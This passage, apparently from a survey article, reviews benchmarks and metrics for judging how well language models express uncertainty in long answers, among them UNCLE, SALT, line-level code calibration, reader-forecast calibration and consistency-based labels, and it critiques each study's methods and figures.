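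| Factual accuracy | How many of the definite answers are correct? | 63/95, or 66% |
| Uncertain accuracy | How many of the uncertain answers are about unknown facts? | 3/5, or 60% |
| Known to correct rate | How many known facts does the model state correctly? | 60/70, or 86% |
| Unknown to uncertain rate | How many unknown facts does the model express uncertainty about? | 3/30, or 10% |
| Expression accuracy | How many facts are either known and correct, or unknown and uncertain? | 63/100, or 63% |

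The ten models tested rarely expressed uncertainty about unknown facts. In long answers, they did so for between 0.8% (Llama 3 70B) and 6.0% (GPT-4) of those facts, although they correctly stated 79% to 96% of known facts. Eight of the ten did slightly better on the short questions. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

When the models did express uncertainty, it was often about facts they knew. Uncertain accuracy ranged from 37% to 58% for the six models the paper classes as open, and from 8% to 32% for the four it classes as closed. One passage in the paper ranks the closed models higher, but the paper's table and introduction support the order given here.

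The definition of "known" probably makes these figures look worse. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five has a 67% chance of giving at least one correct answer in five attempts, so the fact usually counts as known and the model loses points for expressing uncertainty. *UNCLE* suggests using more samples or adding a category for facts that a model may know. The extra category would help, but using ten samples with the same rule would make the problem worse by raising the chance to 89%.

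The researchers also tried to train models to express uncertainty. Training on long answers raised Llama 3 8B's unknown-to-uncertain rate from 1% to 41% but lowered its known-to-correct rate from 82% to 58%, so its expression accuracy stayed at about 51%. On the short questions, the same training raised expression accuracy from 56% to 65%.

Two people checked 100 of GPT-4o's grades and found error rates of 5% for long answers and 3% for short ones. Some errors involved questions with several correct answers. The reference answers can also be incomplete. For example, the only distribution format listed for *V for Vendetta* is video on demand, so GPT-4o might mark "DVD" as incorrect even though the film also came out on DVD.

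*UNCLE* grades only the aspects listed in the prompt. If the prompt asks for the producer of *V for Vendetta*, leaving the producer out counts as an error, but a false story about the filming wouldn't affect the score. The researchers restrict the aspects to make models comparable, but this means a good result doesn't show whether a model is appropriately uncertain about other details it adds.

### The datasets compared

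Each dataset is strong in some respects and weak in others:

| Dataset | Size | What gets a label | Source of the label | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiBio GPT-3 | 238 passages, 1,908 sentences | Sentence | People | 201 sentences graded twice, kappa 0.75 for right or wrong |
| FactualBio | 21 biographies, 150 claims | Claim | People | All labels are human |
| *MUCH* | 4,873 answers, 20,751 claims | Short piece of text | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with a Wikipedia page | 865 claims, kappa 0.82 and 0.85 |
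| PsiloQA | About 70,000 answers | Exact words | GPT-4o with a Wikipedia passage | 100 answers, overlap 0.71 |
| EnokiQA | 3,990 labelled answers | Fact and exact words | Qwen3.5-9B with a Wikipedia article | 100 answers, F1 0.57 for exact words |
| *UNCLE* | 3,932 long prompts | Aspect named in the prompt | Wikidata, with GPT-4o comparing answers | 100 samples, 5% errors on long answers |

The values in the last column measure different things, so they aren't comparable. The checks are also small compared with the datasets. If 5 of 100 labels are wrong, for example, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. PsiloQA's check covers only one of its 14 languages, so it provides no direct evidence about the labels in the other 13.

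All six datasets also take their subjects from Wikipedia or Wikidata. Language models train on a lot of Wikipedia text, so their confidence may be more accurate on these subjects than on others. A method that does well on all six datasets could still fail on a company's internal reports or on advice about a particular patient.

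## What do long tasks with one computable answer show?

Some long tasks have only one correct answer, which a program can compute, such as the product of two matrices. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark called SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target) from such tasks and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. No person or language model judges the answers, so a judge's mistakes can't explain a low AUROC. But the tasks are nothing like writing a biography, and the rule for matching a model's answer to the correct one causes its own problems.

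### How SALT makes its own answer key

For most tasks, a program generates random inputs of a chosen size and computes the full correct output before any model sees the problem. It can generate unlimited new problems, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The model is prompted to put its final answer between markers. Another program extracts that answer, splits it into items, and compares each one with the item in the same position in the correct output. An item is right only if it matches exactly, apart from spacing.

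Suppose the problem is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

and the model writes 48 instead of 50. Three of the four entries are right, so precision is 75% for single items. It is 50% for lines, because the second row contains an error, and the matrix as a whole is wrong.

The main results cover six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to write | Problems | Average items per answer |
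|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 13 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of every variable that follows from some formulas | 400 | 21 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 3 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 300 | 29 |
| DNA translation | The partner of each letter in a DNA string (A with T, C with G) | 300 | 97 |
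| Words collection | All words of one kind, such as colours, in the order a text mentions them | 300 | 20 |

Matrix multiplication is hardly a long task, since its answers average fewer than three entries. It still counts as much as DNA translation in the overall results, because the researchers compute each measure separately for each task and then average across tasks.

Two more tasks, ARC-AGI and Maze, have separate results because computing limits prevented running every model on them. In ARC-AGI, the model infers a rule from example grids and fills in a new one. Models often got many cells right but seldom the whole grid. In Maze, the model finds the shortest path through a grid with obstacles. The models that found better paths were worse at ranking their own right steps above their wrong ones.

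### One missing item can make the rest wrong

Amit and colleagues describe SALT as a "zero-noise" benchmark. The correct output is certain, but each item's label also depends on its position. Suppose a text mentions ten colours, and a model lists nine of them in order, leaving out the third. The first two match the key, but the other seven are each one place too early and count as wrong, so precision is 22%.

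The same omission can make a useful confidence score look almost useless. Suppose the model assigns 0.60 to the first colour after the gap and 0.95 to each of the other eight, so the only low score is at the point of the error. Of the 14 pairs of one correct and one incorrect item, the score ranks two correctly and ties on the other 12, which gives an AUROC of 0.57.

To see how much position matters, the researchers also scored the answers with an alignment algorithm, which can skip items in either list to find as many matches as possible in the same order. With alignment, all nine colours count as correct, so precision is 100%, and the omission lowers only recall, to 90%. Alignment raised precision across the tasks, especially for first-order logic, where the model must list variables in a fixed order.

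They kept strict matching for the main results because a correct number in the wrong row of a matrix is often as harmful as a wrong number. This is a good reason for matrices but a weaker one for a list of colours. They also argue that alignment can distort precision, but their example doesn't show this. When the key is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3, they say alignment lowers precision from 50% to 40%. But their own formula divides the matches by the number of items written, so alignment raises precision to 100%.

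The alignment experiment reports how precision changes but not how AUROC does, so some of the weak ranking in the main results may come from shifted positions rather than poor confidence scores.

### Ranking single items and whole lines

The researchers tested more than 50 models, from one with half a billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. For many of them, the within-answer AUROC for single items was between 0.45 and 0.7, so their confidence was at best modestly useful for identifying which items were wrong.

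Pooled AUROC was significantly higher for lines than for single items. To see how this can happen, suppose the model's confidence in the matrix example is 0.95 and 0.90 for the first row, and 0.85 and 0.88 for the second, where the last entry is wrong. The wrong entry ranks above one of the three right ones, so the AUROC for entries is 0.67. Multiplying the confidences in each row gives 0.86 for the right row and 0.75 for the wrong one, so the AUROC for lines is 1.

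Line length may also contribute. If each item has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a line of two items is right 81% of the time and a line of ten only 35%. A score that falls with length would rank lines well even if it held no information about which item is wrong. This link between length and error would be real rather than a labeller's bias, because SALT's labels come from exact matching.

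Amit and colleagues use pooled AUROC for lines as their main ranking measure because it gives the clearest signal. Someone looking for one wrong entry in a matrix needs the within-answer AUROC for single items, which is much lower.

They compared eight scores based on token probabilities with two kinds of self-report, the probability the model assigns to "True" and the confidence it states as a number. Token probabilities did significantly better at both calibration and ranking. The best score for ranking was the sum of the log probabilities, which gives the same order as the product of the probabilities, with no correction for length. The comparison left out predictors trained on internal activations and agreement between samples, which is the basis of the best scores on biographies.

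Raw token probabilities also became less calibrated as answers went on, with the ECE of the average probability rising from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. Replacing scores with bin averages lowers ECE but worsens ranking, so the researchers report each measure with the rescaling that suits it best. This means their best ECE and best AUROC can come from different versions of a score. Binning also requires labelled answers from the same model and task, which a program can supply for DNA strings but not for biographies.

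### How earlier errors affect later output

SALT's models were more accurate early in an answer than later. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Strict matching exaggerates this pattern, because a single omission causes all later items to be marked wrong.

The researchers therefore ran an experiment on DNA translation. They took a model's own answer, chose a position, and replaced some of the earlier items, either swapping correct ones for random wrong ones or wrong ones for correct ones. They then had the model write the item at the chosen position again. In about 51,000 trials, corrupting the earlier output lowered the chance of a correct item by 0.23 on average, and repairing it raised the chance by 0.12. The share of errors in the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as the share in the last ten items.

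The correct partner of a DNA letter depends only on the input, so an earlier mistake gives the model no logical reason to make another. One possible explanation is that the model uses its own output to keep its place in the string. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a similar result in another step-by-step task, where inserted blocks of text harmed the model's running count far more than its processing of each item. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that random corruptions may also affect a model differently from its own mistakes.

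They conclude that earlier errors drive later ones, while length has a limited effect, most of which occurs in the first 67 items. But their own estimates suggest that length matters a good deal. When all earlier items are right, the predicted chance that the next one is right falls from 0.92 at the start to 0.23 in the longest answers. That drop of 0.69 is larger than the average effect of about 0.4 from changing all earlier items from wrong to right. However, they didn't vary length experimentally, so other differences between early and late positions may explain part of the drop.

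Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a scoring rule that avoids the problem of shifted positions. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model receives a word and adds the word's number to a running total. A turn is scored as right if the model adds the correct amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

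The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The larger the share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct. The exception was Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, whose accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier total was wrong.

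In SALT's data, by contrast, reasoning models did as badly as ordinary models after earlier mistakes. The two results don't necessarily conflict. In the running-total task, the model can think before every turn, and Sinha and colleagues observed that it didn't refer back to its earlier totals. In SALT, the model reasons first and then writes the whole answer in one go. SALT's comparison also uses unaltered answers with strict matching, so an omission counts against both kinds of model.

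### Reasoning raises accuracy but can worsen ranking

To study reasoning, Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and size, one of them trained to reason before answering. They also tested ordinary models with a chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made answers more accurate but confidence scores worse at separating right items from wrong ones. The paper gives two very different sizes for this loss:

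| Compared with an ordinary model and prompt | Precision | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text, reasoning | 78.2% higher | 60.8% lower | 23.3% lower |
| Appendix, reasoning model | About 78% higher | About 16% lower | About 5% lower |
| Appendix, reasoning model with chain-of-thought prompt | About 78% higher | About 21% lower | About 11.6% lower |

For chain-of-thought prompting alone, the appendix reports an AUROC loss of about 2%. Its figures are medians, and the main text gives no method for combining the pairs. A different kind of average could explain part of the gap, but the two precision figures are almost identical. From an AUROC of 0.80, a 5% loss would leave 0.76 and a 23.3% loss would leave 0.61, so the paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

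The lower ECE seems to result from higher accuracy. Once the researchers accounted for precision, reasoning had no significant effect on ECE. ECE fell as precision rose to about 60%, then rose again in more accurate models. One of the rescaling methods could produce this pattern by itself, because it gives every model an average confidence near 0.5, which matches the accuracy of a model that is right about half the time.

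The ranking is probably worse because SALT computes confidence only from the final answer. If a model has already written 48 in its reasoning, it will copy 48 into the answer with a probability near 1, just as it would have copied 50. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) shows confidence growing this way during a safety check, where a model first gave a harmless input a 9% probability of being unsafe and raised it to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Reasoning may also remove the easy errors, which would leave errors that are harder to detect with any score.

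Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested reasoning more directly by switching the thinking mode of two Qwen3 models on and off, which leaves their weights unchanged. The models answered each mathematics or multiple-choice question eight times, and a program graded the final answers by exact match. For the 8B model, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with thinking off, but more likely to be wrong with thinking on. On open-ended mathematics, however, output length predicted correctness as well with thinking on as with it off.

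Reasoning also made wrong answers more alike. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the 8B model to the same problem matched 38% of the time with thinking off and 51% with it on. The match rate rose in all ten combinations of model and dataset. To check whether this was only because reasoning leaves harder problems unsolved, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The match rate still rose in all nine combinations with enough of these problems. This matters for agreement scores because they can't detect an error that the model repeats.

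Agreement between samples may still be the safer choice for reasoning models. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning made scores based on token probabilities worse at ranking and scores based on agreement better. The two results are compatible because a reasoning model can make fewer errors overall and still repeat the ones it makes.

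The effect of reasoning on calibration also varies between models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised the ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini but only 2 for Claude. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) collected 685,000 long responses to science questions and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, pushes token probabilities towards the extremes. Reasoning seemed to reduce this effect in some providers' models.

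### Program code checked by tests

Code is closer to ordinary long-form writing than a DNA string is, since many different programs can solve the same problem. Tests can check any of these programs by running it and comparing its output with the expected result, but a failed test doesn't show which line is wrong.

Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, labelled single lines of code by repairing failed programs. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B write functions for problems with hidden tests. When a program failed, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 tried to fix it with as few changes as possible. The researchers kept the smallest fix that passed the tests and labelled the lines it changed as wrong.

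These labels are approximate, as Gros and Devanbu acknowledge. Another fix of the same size might change a different line. For 112 of GPT-4o's programs, they had to use a reference solution instead, which replaced 65% of the program on average and so probably marked some good lines as wrong. They also discarded 407 of GPT-4o's 953 failed programs, most of them from one dataset, because these had neither a working fix nor a reference solution. The test therefore probably leaves out many of the hardest errors.

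The table shows how well different scores identified wrong lines. The ECE columns are for GPT-4o:

| Confidence score | AUROC, GPT-4o | AUROC, Qwen | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Agreement with five new samples | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Self-report for each line | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Predictor using a 0.5B model's activations | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
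| Predictor using a 7B model's activations | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Self-reports ranked lines better than token probabilities, the reverse of SALT's result. This may be because the prompt let the models reason about the code before rating it. Token probabilities have the lowest ECE after rescaling only because nearly all their scores are then close to the average accuracy, like the constant 0.60 in the ten-question test.

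The trained predictors lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar code. When trained only on the other datasets and tested on functions from real GitHub projects, they reached an AUROC of 0.66 for GPT-4o's code with the smaller model's activations and 0.63 with the larger's. Agreement between samples, which needs labels only for rescaling, reached 0.75 on the same functions.

In mathematical solutions, too, a program can check the final answer but not the steps that lead to it. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and o3 mark the wrong parts of solutions to test a detector on errors within them. The labels therefore come from language-model judges again, even though each problem has a known answer.

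### Do the results apply to prose?

Amit and colleagues compared SALT with established tests of short answers and found that models that are accurate on SALT tend to do well on those tests too. SALT's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.84 with the ranking from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.73 with the ranking from LLM-Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

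It is less clear whether the same confidence scores do well on other tests. The researchers ranked their eight token-probability scores on SALT and on other tests. The rankings from SALT's line-level results had a correlation with those from AIME, a mathematics competition, of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE. Agreement with MMLU-Pro was weak. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers rescaled the scores. Eight scores are few for this comparison, and two of them, perplexity and its logarithm, always put items in the same order.

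Neither comparison involves prose, which would probably give different results. SALT's prompts supply nearly all the information the model needs, so most errors are slips in carrying out a procedure, while errors in biographies often come from missing knowledge. SALT's answers also have only one acceptable wording, whereas token probabilities in a biography partly reflect the choice of words. In biographies, token probabilities were much worse than agreement between samples at ranking claims, so SALT's results are a poor basis for choosing a method for prose.

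Tasks with exact checks may still be useful for training. Gros and Devanbu took a predictor trained only on GPT-4o's code and applied it to 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of true and false answers in ordinary language. It had an AUROC of 0.72. This result is for whole answers rather than single claims, and the predictor was overconfident. After the researchers rescaled its scores using HaluBench's labels, its Brier score was 7% better than giving every answer the same average confidence.

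## Can confidence be tested against something other than the truth of each claim?

Matrix products and DNA strings have exact labels but are very different from biographies. Researchers can also keep using biographies and test confidence against something other than correctness. Correctness is by far the most common target in the papers Liang and colleagues surveyed, but there are at least five alternatives. Some still require an answer key or a grader, while others require no outside information.

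### Forecasts by someone who reads the text

A person who reads a biography of Tolle may later need to answer a question, such as when she was born. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses such questions to define calibration for a whole text. A reader sees the text $z$ and a question $x$, and gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $f(x,z)_y$. The model that wrote the text is "linguistically calibrated" for this reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated. Only the question needs a known answer, so nobody has to split the text into claims and label them.

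The definition also gives a reward for training a model. If $y$ is the correct answer, the reward is

$$R = \log f(x,z)_y$$

Suppose the biography gives a 70% chance that Tolle was born in 1931 and a 30% chance that he was born in 1934, the correct year. A reader who accepts these numbers gives 1934 a probability of 0.3, for a reward of -1.20. If the biography states only 1931, the reader gives 1934 a probability of zero. The training program raises this to 0.0001, for a reward of -9.2.

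Exaggerating confidence lowers the average reward. If the model's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice the other 30%, stating 70% confidence in the first choice gives an average reward of -0.61, while stating 95% gives -0.93.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. They first turned trivia questions into prompts, and the model wrote eight paragraphs for each. Claude 2 merged them into one summary that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. Training on these summaries taught the model to express confidence in this way without writing several paragraphs first. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write paragraphs that earned a higher reward. Asking people for every forecast would have been too slow, so they trained two smaller models to imitate Claude's forecasts.

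The researchers then tested the model on new trivia questions, with both Claude and people as readers:

| Model | Accuracy, Claude | ECE, Claude | Accuracy, people | ECE, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be accurate | 63% | 0.37 | 60% | 0.40 |
| First step only | 61% | 0.17 | 57% | 0.16 |
| Both steps | 65% | 0.11 | 60% | 0.12 |

The first row makes the method look better than it is. That model's paragraphs contain no confidence statements, so the researchers set Claude's confidence in them to 1, which makes the ECE equal to one minus the accuracy. Adding almost any expression of doubt would lower the ECE. The drop from 0.17 to 0.11 is better evidence that the reward works. The stated confidences also cover a wide range and roughly match accuracy across it, so the model hasn't just learned to give every answer the same confidence.

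Calibration was worse on less familiar material. The ECE was 0.21 on science exam questions, 0.34 on biomedical questions and 0.27 on biographies. The biography result again depends on automatic labels, because Claude labelled each claim using Wikipedia passages.

All of these results depend on who the reader is. For the fully trained model, people's confidence correlated with Claude's at only 0.63, although people correlated with each other at 0.89 on a smaller sample. Of 117 candidates, 15 passed two rounds of tests, and the researchers later removed five whose judgements agreed too little with Claude's. The researchers told all readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. A marine biologist reading about Tolle wouldn't do that, and might also understand "I believe" differently from Claude.

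The choice of questions matters just as much. Each trivia paragraph is tested on only one question, which is also the source of its prompt. If the question is about Tolle's birth year, a false story about Iceland in the same paragraph doesn't affect the model's score. Good forecasts on trivia therefore don't show that a reader could rely on the rest of the paragraph.

### Grades instead of right or wrong

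A grader can also score the whole answer. Huang and colleagues treat this score as uncertain, because graders can reasonably disagree. An answer might have a 60% chance of earning 4 out of 5 and a 40% chance of earning 3. They express the model's confidence in the same way, as a probability for each possible score.

They obtain that distribution in two ways. In the first, the model grades its own answer several times without seeing a reference answer, and the share of times it gives each score becomes its confidence in that score. In the second, the model writes more answers to the same question, and the distribution comes from how similar they are to the original answer.

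To measure calibration, they compute an ECE for each score $s$ and weight it by how often answers earn that score:

$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s \Pr(\text{score}=s)\,\text{ECE}(s)$$

If a model gives "4 out of 5" a confidence of 30% on each of 100 answers, about 30 of them should earn a 4. ECE-M measures how far the model departs from this, but it ignores how far apart the scores are. If every answer earns a 4, a model that is always certain of a 5 and one that is always certain of a 0 both have an ECE-M of 1, the worst possible value.

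Huang and colleagues therefore also report the correlation between the average score the model predicts for each answer and the average score the grader gives it. The correlation takes the distance between scores into account but is unaffected by constant errors, so a model that overestimates every score by one point can still have a perfect correlation.

The table shows averages over five models, including Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5:

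| Task | ECE-M, self-grading | ECE-M, similarity | Correlation, self-grading | Correlation, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (factual questions) | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| QAMPARI (lists of names) | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ELI5 (explanations) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

Similarity between answers worked better than the other method on the two factual tasks. It was badly calibrated on summaries, perhaps because two good summaries can differ a lot. Neither method had a correlation above 0.27 on explanations or summaries, so both were poor at identifying the better answers.

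This approach still needs a labeller. GPT-4 graded every task except QAMPARI, where a program compared the names with a reference list. On ASQA, GPT-4's grades correlated at 0.76 with human grades, compared with 0.48 for the dataset's usual metric. But Huang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to give longer answers higher grades, so a confidence score that also depends on length could share this bias. A grade can also combine accuracy with qualities such as coherence and relevance, so if Tolle's biography gets 4 out of 5, the missing point could be for an error in her birth year or for clumsy writing.

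### Whether the wording matches the model's own doubt

No answer key is necessary to check whether a model sounds as sure as it is. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare two numbers for each claim $A$ in a response $R$. Decisiveness, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability that a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. Internal confidence, $\text{conf}(A)$, is the share of further sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap over the $n$ claims:

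$$\text{faithfulness}(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{A \in R} |\text{dec}(A) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

The measure can give a false statement a perfect score, as these invented examples show. Tolle's real birth year is 1934.

| Statement | Years in 20 further answers | dec | conf | Faithfulness | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tolle was born in 1931" | 1931 in all 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| "Tolle was born in 1934" | 1934 in 10, 1931 in 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
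| "Tolle may have been born in 1931" | 1934 in 10, 1931 in 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

The first model passes even though its confident answer is wrong. The second gets a low score for a correct answer because it states that answer as fact but contradicts it half the time.

Yona and colleagues tested short answers, where nearly every sample addresses the same fact. In long answers, many samples would omit the fact, and this formula counts an omission as agreement. If a model invents a medal for Tolle in one biography and no other sample mentions medals, the claim gets a confidence of 1. *MetaFaith* (2025) applies the same faithfulness formula to responses with several claims, where the treatment of omissions matters.

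To compare models, Yona and colleagues group answers by internal confidence, average the faithfulness in each group, and then average over the groups. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). Without the grouping, a model that is usually confident could score well just by always sounding certain, instead of getting about 0.5.

With an ordinary prompt, five models from the Gemini and GPT families never hedged on two sets of factual questions, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling them to express uncertainty helped little in most cases. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one dataset. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* gives a typical range of 0.5 to 0.7 for state-of-the-art models in 2026.

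These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can score well even when its wording is unrelated to its internal confidence. If a model hedges every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5, and its confidence levels are evenly spread, the average gap between the two is 0.25 and its cMFG is 0.75. That is higher than every result in Yona and colleagues' tests, although a reader couldn't use the hedges to tell which claims to doubt. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) both describe 0.5 as the score for unrelated wording, which is true of a model that always sounds certain but not in general. A cMFG score therefore means little unless researchers also report how strongly decisiveness and confidence correlate.

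In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) extend the test to the steps a model writes before its answer. They estimate internal confidence in three ways. One combines token probabilities with the network's internal activations, and another uses only token probabilities. The third gives the model its own text up to a certain step, samples ten continuations, and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

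Their results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, show how little faithfulness depends on truth. The model solved 87% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, but only 11% of those in HLE, a set of expert questions:

| Source of internal confidence | Confidence, AIME | Confidence, HLE | Faithfulness, AIME | Faithfulness, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and token probabilities | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
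| Token probabilities alone | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Sampled continuations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

With sampled continuations, faithfulness was almost the same on both datasets despite the large difference in accuracy. These values come from a modified cMFG that covers only the range of confidence the model uses, so they aren't directly comparable with Yona and colleagues' scores.

The table also shows that "internal confidence" depends on how it is measured. On HLE, the same model's average ranges from 0.61 to 0.82. Part of this variation comes from arbitrary choices of scale. The raw token-probability score has no upper limit, so the researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. A different divisor would leave the order of uncapped scores unchanged but could change their faithfulness.

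Another weakness of sampling continuations is that all ten start from the same earlier text, so if that text contains a mistake, they may all build on it. The same problem led a model to give consistent details about an Irish architect who didn't exist.

Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason doesn't by itself make its wording more faithful. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed with reasoning models. Developers can also train for faithfulness directly, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), but greater faithfulness would not show that the model's claims are true.

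### The model's own consistency as the label

The labels in *SpanUQ*, as noted earlier, measure disagreement among a model's own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the main answer into claims and checks whether each of 20 further samples supports a claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The uncertainty label is

$$u = \frac{\text{contradicting samples}}{\text{supporting samples} + \text{contradicting samples}}$$

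If 3 samples support Tolle's birth year, 9 contradict it and 8 don't mention it, the label is 9/12, or 0.75. If no sample supports or contradicts a claim, the researchers drop it. This removed about 18,000 of 311,000 spans, probably including many of the unusual details a reader would most want to check.

The researchers used these labels to train a small predictor that estimates uncertainty from the model's internal activations, without further sampling. Labelling answers to 20,000 prompts cost about $1,000 in calls to Claude, and the sampling took about 40 hours of GPU time.

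To find out whether the labels also indicate errors, five people checked 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B's answers. They had to cite an outside source for every judgement. The last column is calculated from the published percentages:

| Uncertainty label | Spans | Judged false | Number false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
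| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Spans with higher uncertainty labels were wrong more often. People confirmed that 77.7% of the 291 spans with a label of at least 0.5 were wrong, and they found errors in 8.6% of the spans below 0.5. Because far more spans fell below 0.5, that group still contained about 147 errors, compared with 226 among the uncertain spans. Treating only labels of 0.5 or more as errors would therefore miss about 39% of the false spans.

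Only about 91 of the 147 missed errors had a label below 0.2. For the others, at least a fifth of the samples that took a position contradicted the claim, so they don't fit the paper's description of the missed errors as confident hallucinations that the model repeats in every sample. A lower threshold would catch some of these errors, but it would also flag more true claims.

The opposite mistake was high uncertainty about a true claim. The researchers examined 45 such cases and found that the samples did conflict in 40, so the label was right about the model's inconsistency even though the claim was true. Only one person judged each span, so the study can't show how often the human judges were wrong.

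Using consistency labels to compare confidence scores is circular, because a score that measures agreement among samples has an advantage when the label measures the same thing. If the model repeats a false birth year in every sample, the confidence score is high, the labeled uncertainty is low, and the test counts this as a success.

The paper's own results suggest that this matters. One test used consistency labels, and the other used the human judgements to measure how many errors remained after removing the most uncertain fifth of the spans:

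| Score | AUROC with consistency labels | Errors remaining, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *SpanUQ*'s predictor | 0.94 | 10.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among samples) | 0.81 | 16.1% |
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 15.2% |
| Probability of "True" | 0.53 | 16.8% |
| Random order | 0.50 | 18.6% |

When the labels measure consistency, SelfCheckGPT does far better than token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. With human labels, SelfCheckGPT is 0.9 percentage points behind, a gap that could be chance. The two columns use different measures and different sets of spans, but SelfCheckGPT's large advantage still disappears. The predictor trained on consistency labels remains the best with human labels, so it has learned something about real errors too.

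### Changing the prompt

A researcher who deliberately makes some prompts harder knows which ones changed without checking any answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues propose two tests of this kind. One uses prompts from a different source than the training data, and the other uses altered versions of ordinary prompts. They argue that uncertainty on either set should not be lower than on ordinary prompts.

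The usual measure is again the AUROC, with the labels "changed" and "unchanged" replacing "wrong" and "right". These labels contain no judging errors because the researcher made the changes or chose the source.

However, a high AUROC requires uncertainty to rise when the prompt is altered, whereas the stated requirement is only that it should not fall. Suppose a prompt misspells Tolle's name, but the model recognises her and writes the same biography as before. The model has no reason to be less confident, and equal confidence on both versions meets the requirement, but it gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance. A confidence score that dropped with every spelling mistake would get a higher AUROC, even if it were useless for finding false claims. The test is therefore more informative when the change removes something the model needs, such as the detail that distinguishes two people with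 the same name.

Unfamiliar prompts are hard to identify because developers rarely publish all of a model's training data, and a subject that seems obscure to the researcher may be familiar to the model. Both tests also give one label to each prompt, so they don't show which claims in a long answer deserve less confidence.

### Which question each test answers

The five tests measure different things, so a good result on one can't stand in for a result on another:

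| Test | Question it answers | Outside information needed | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader forecasts | Can this reader make calibrated forecasts from the text? | Questions with known answers | A false claim that no question covers |
| Graded quality | Does the model know how good its answer is? | A grader or reference answer | A single false claim in a good answer |
| Faithful wording | Does the model sound as sure as it is? | None about the facts | A false claim made consistently and confidently |
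| Consistency labels | Can a score predict disagreement among the model's answers? | None about the facts | A false claim that every sample repeats |
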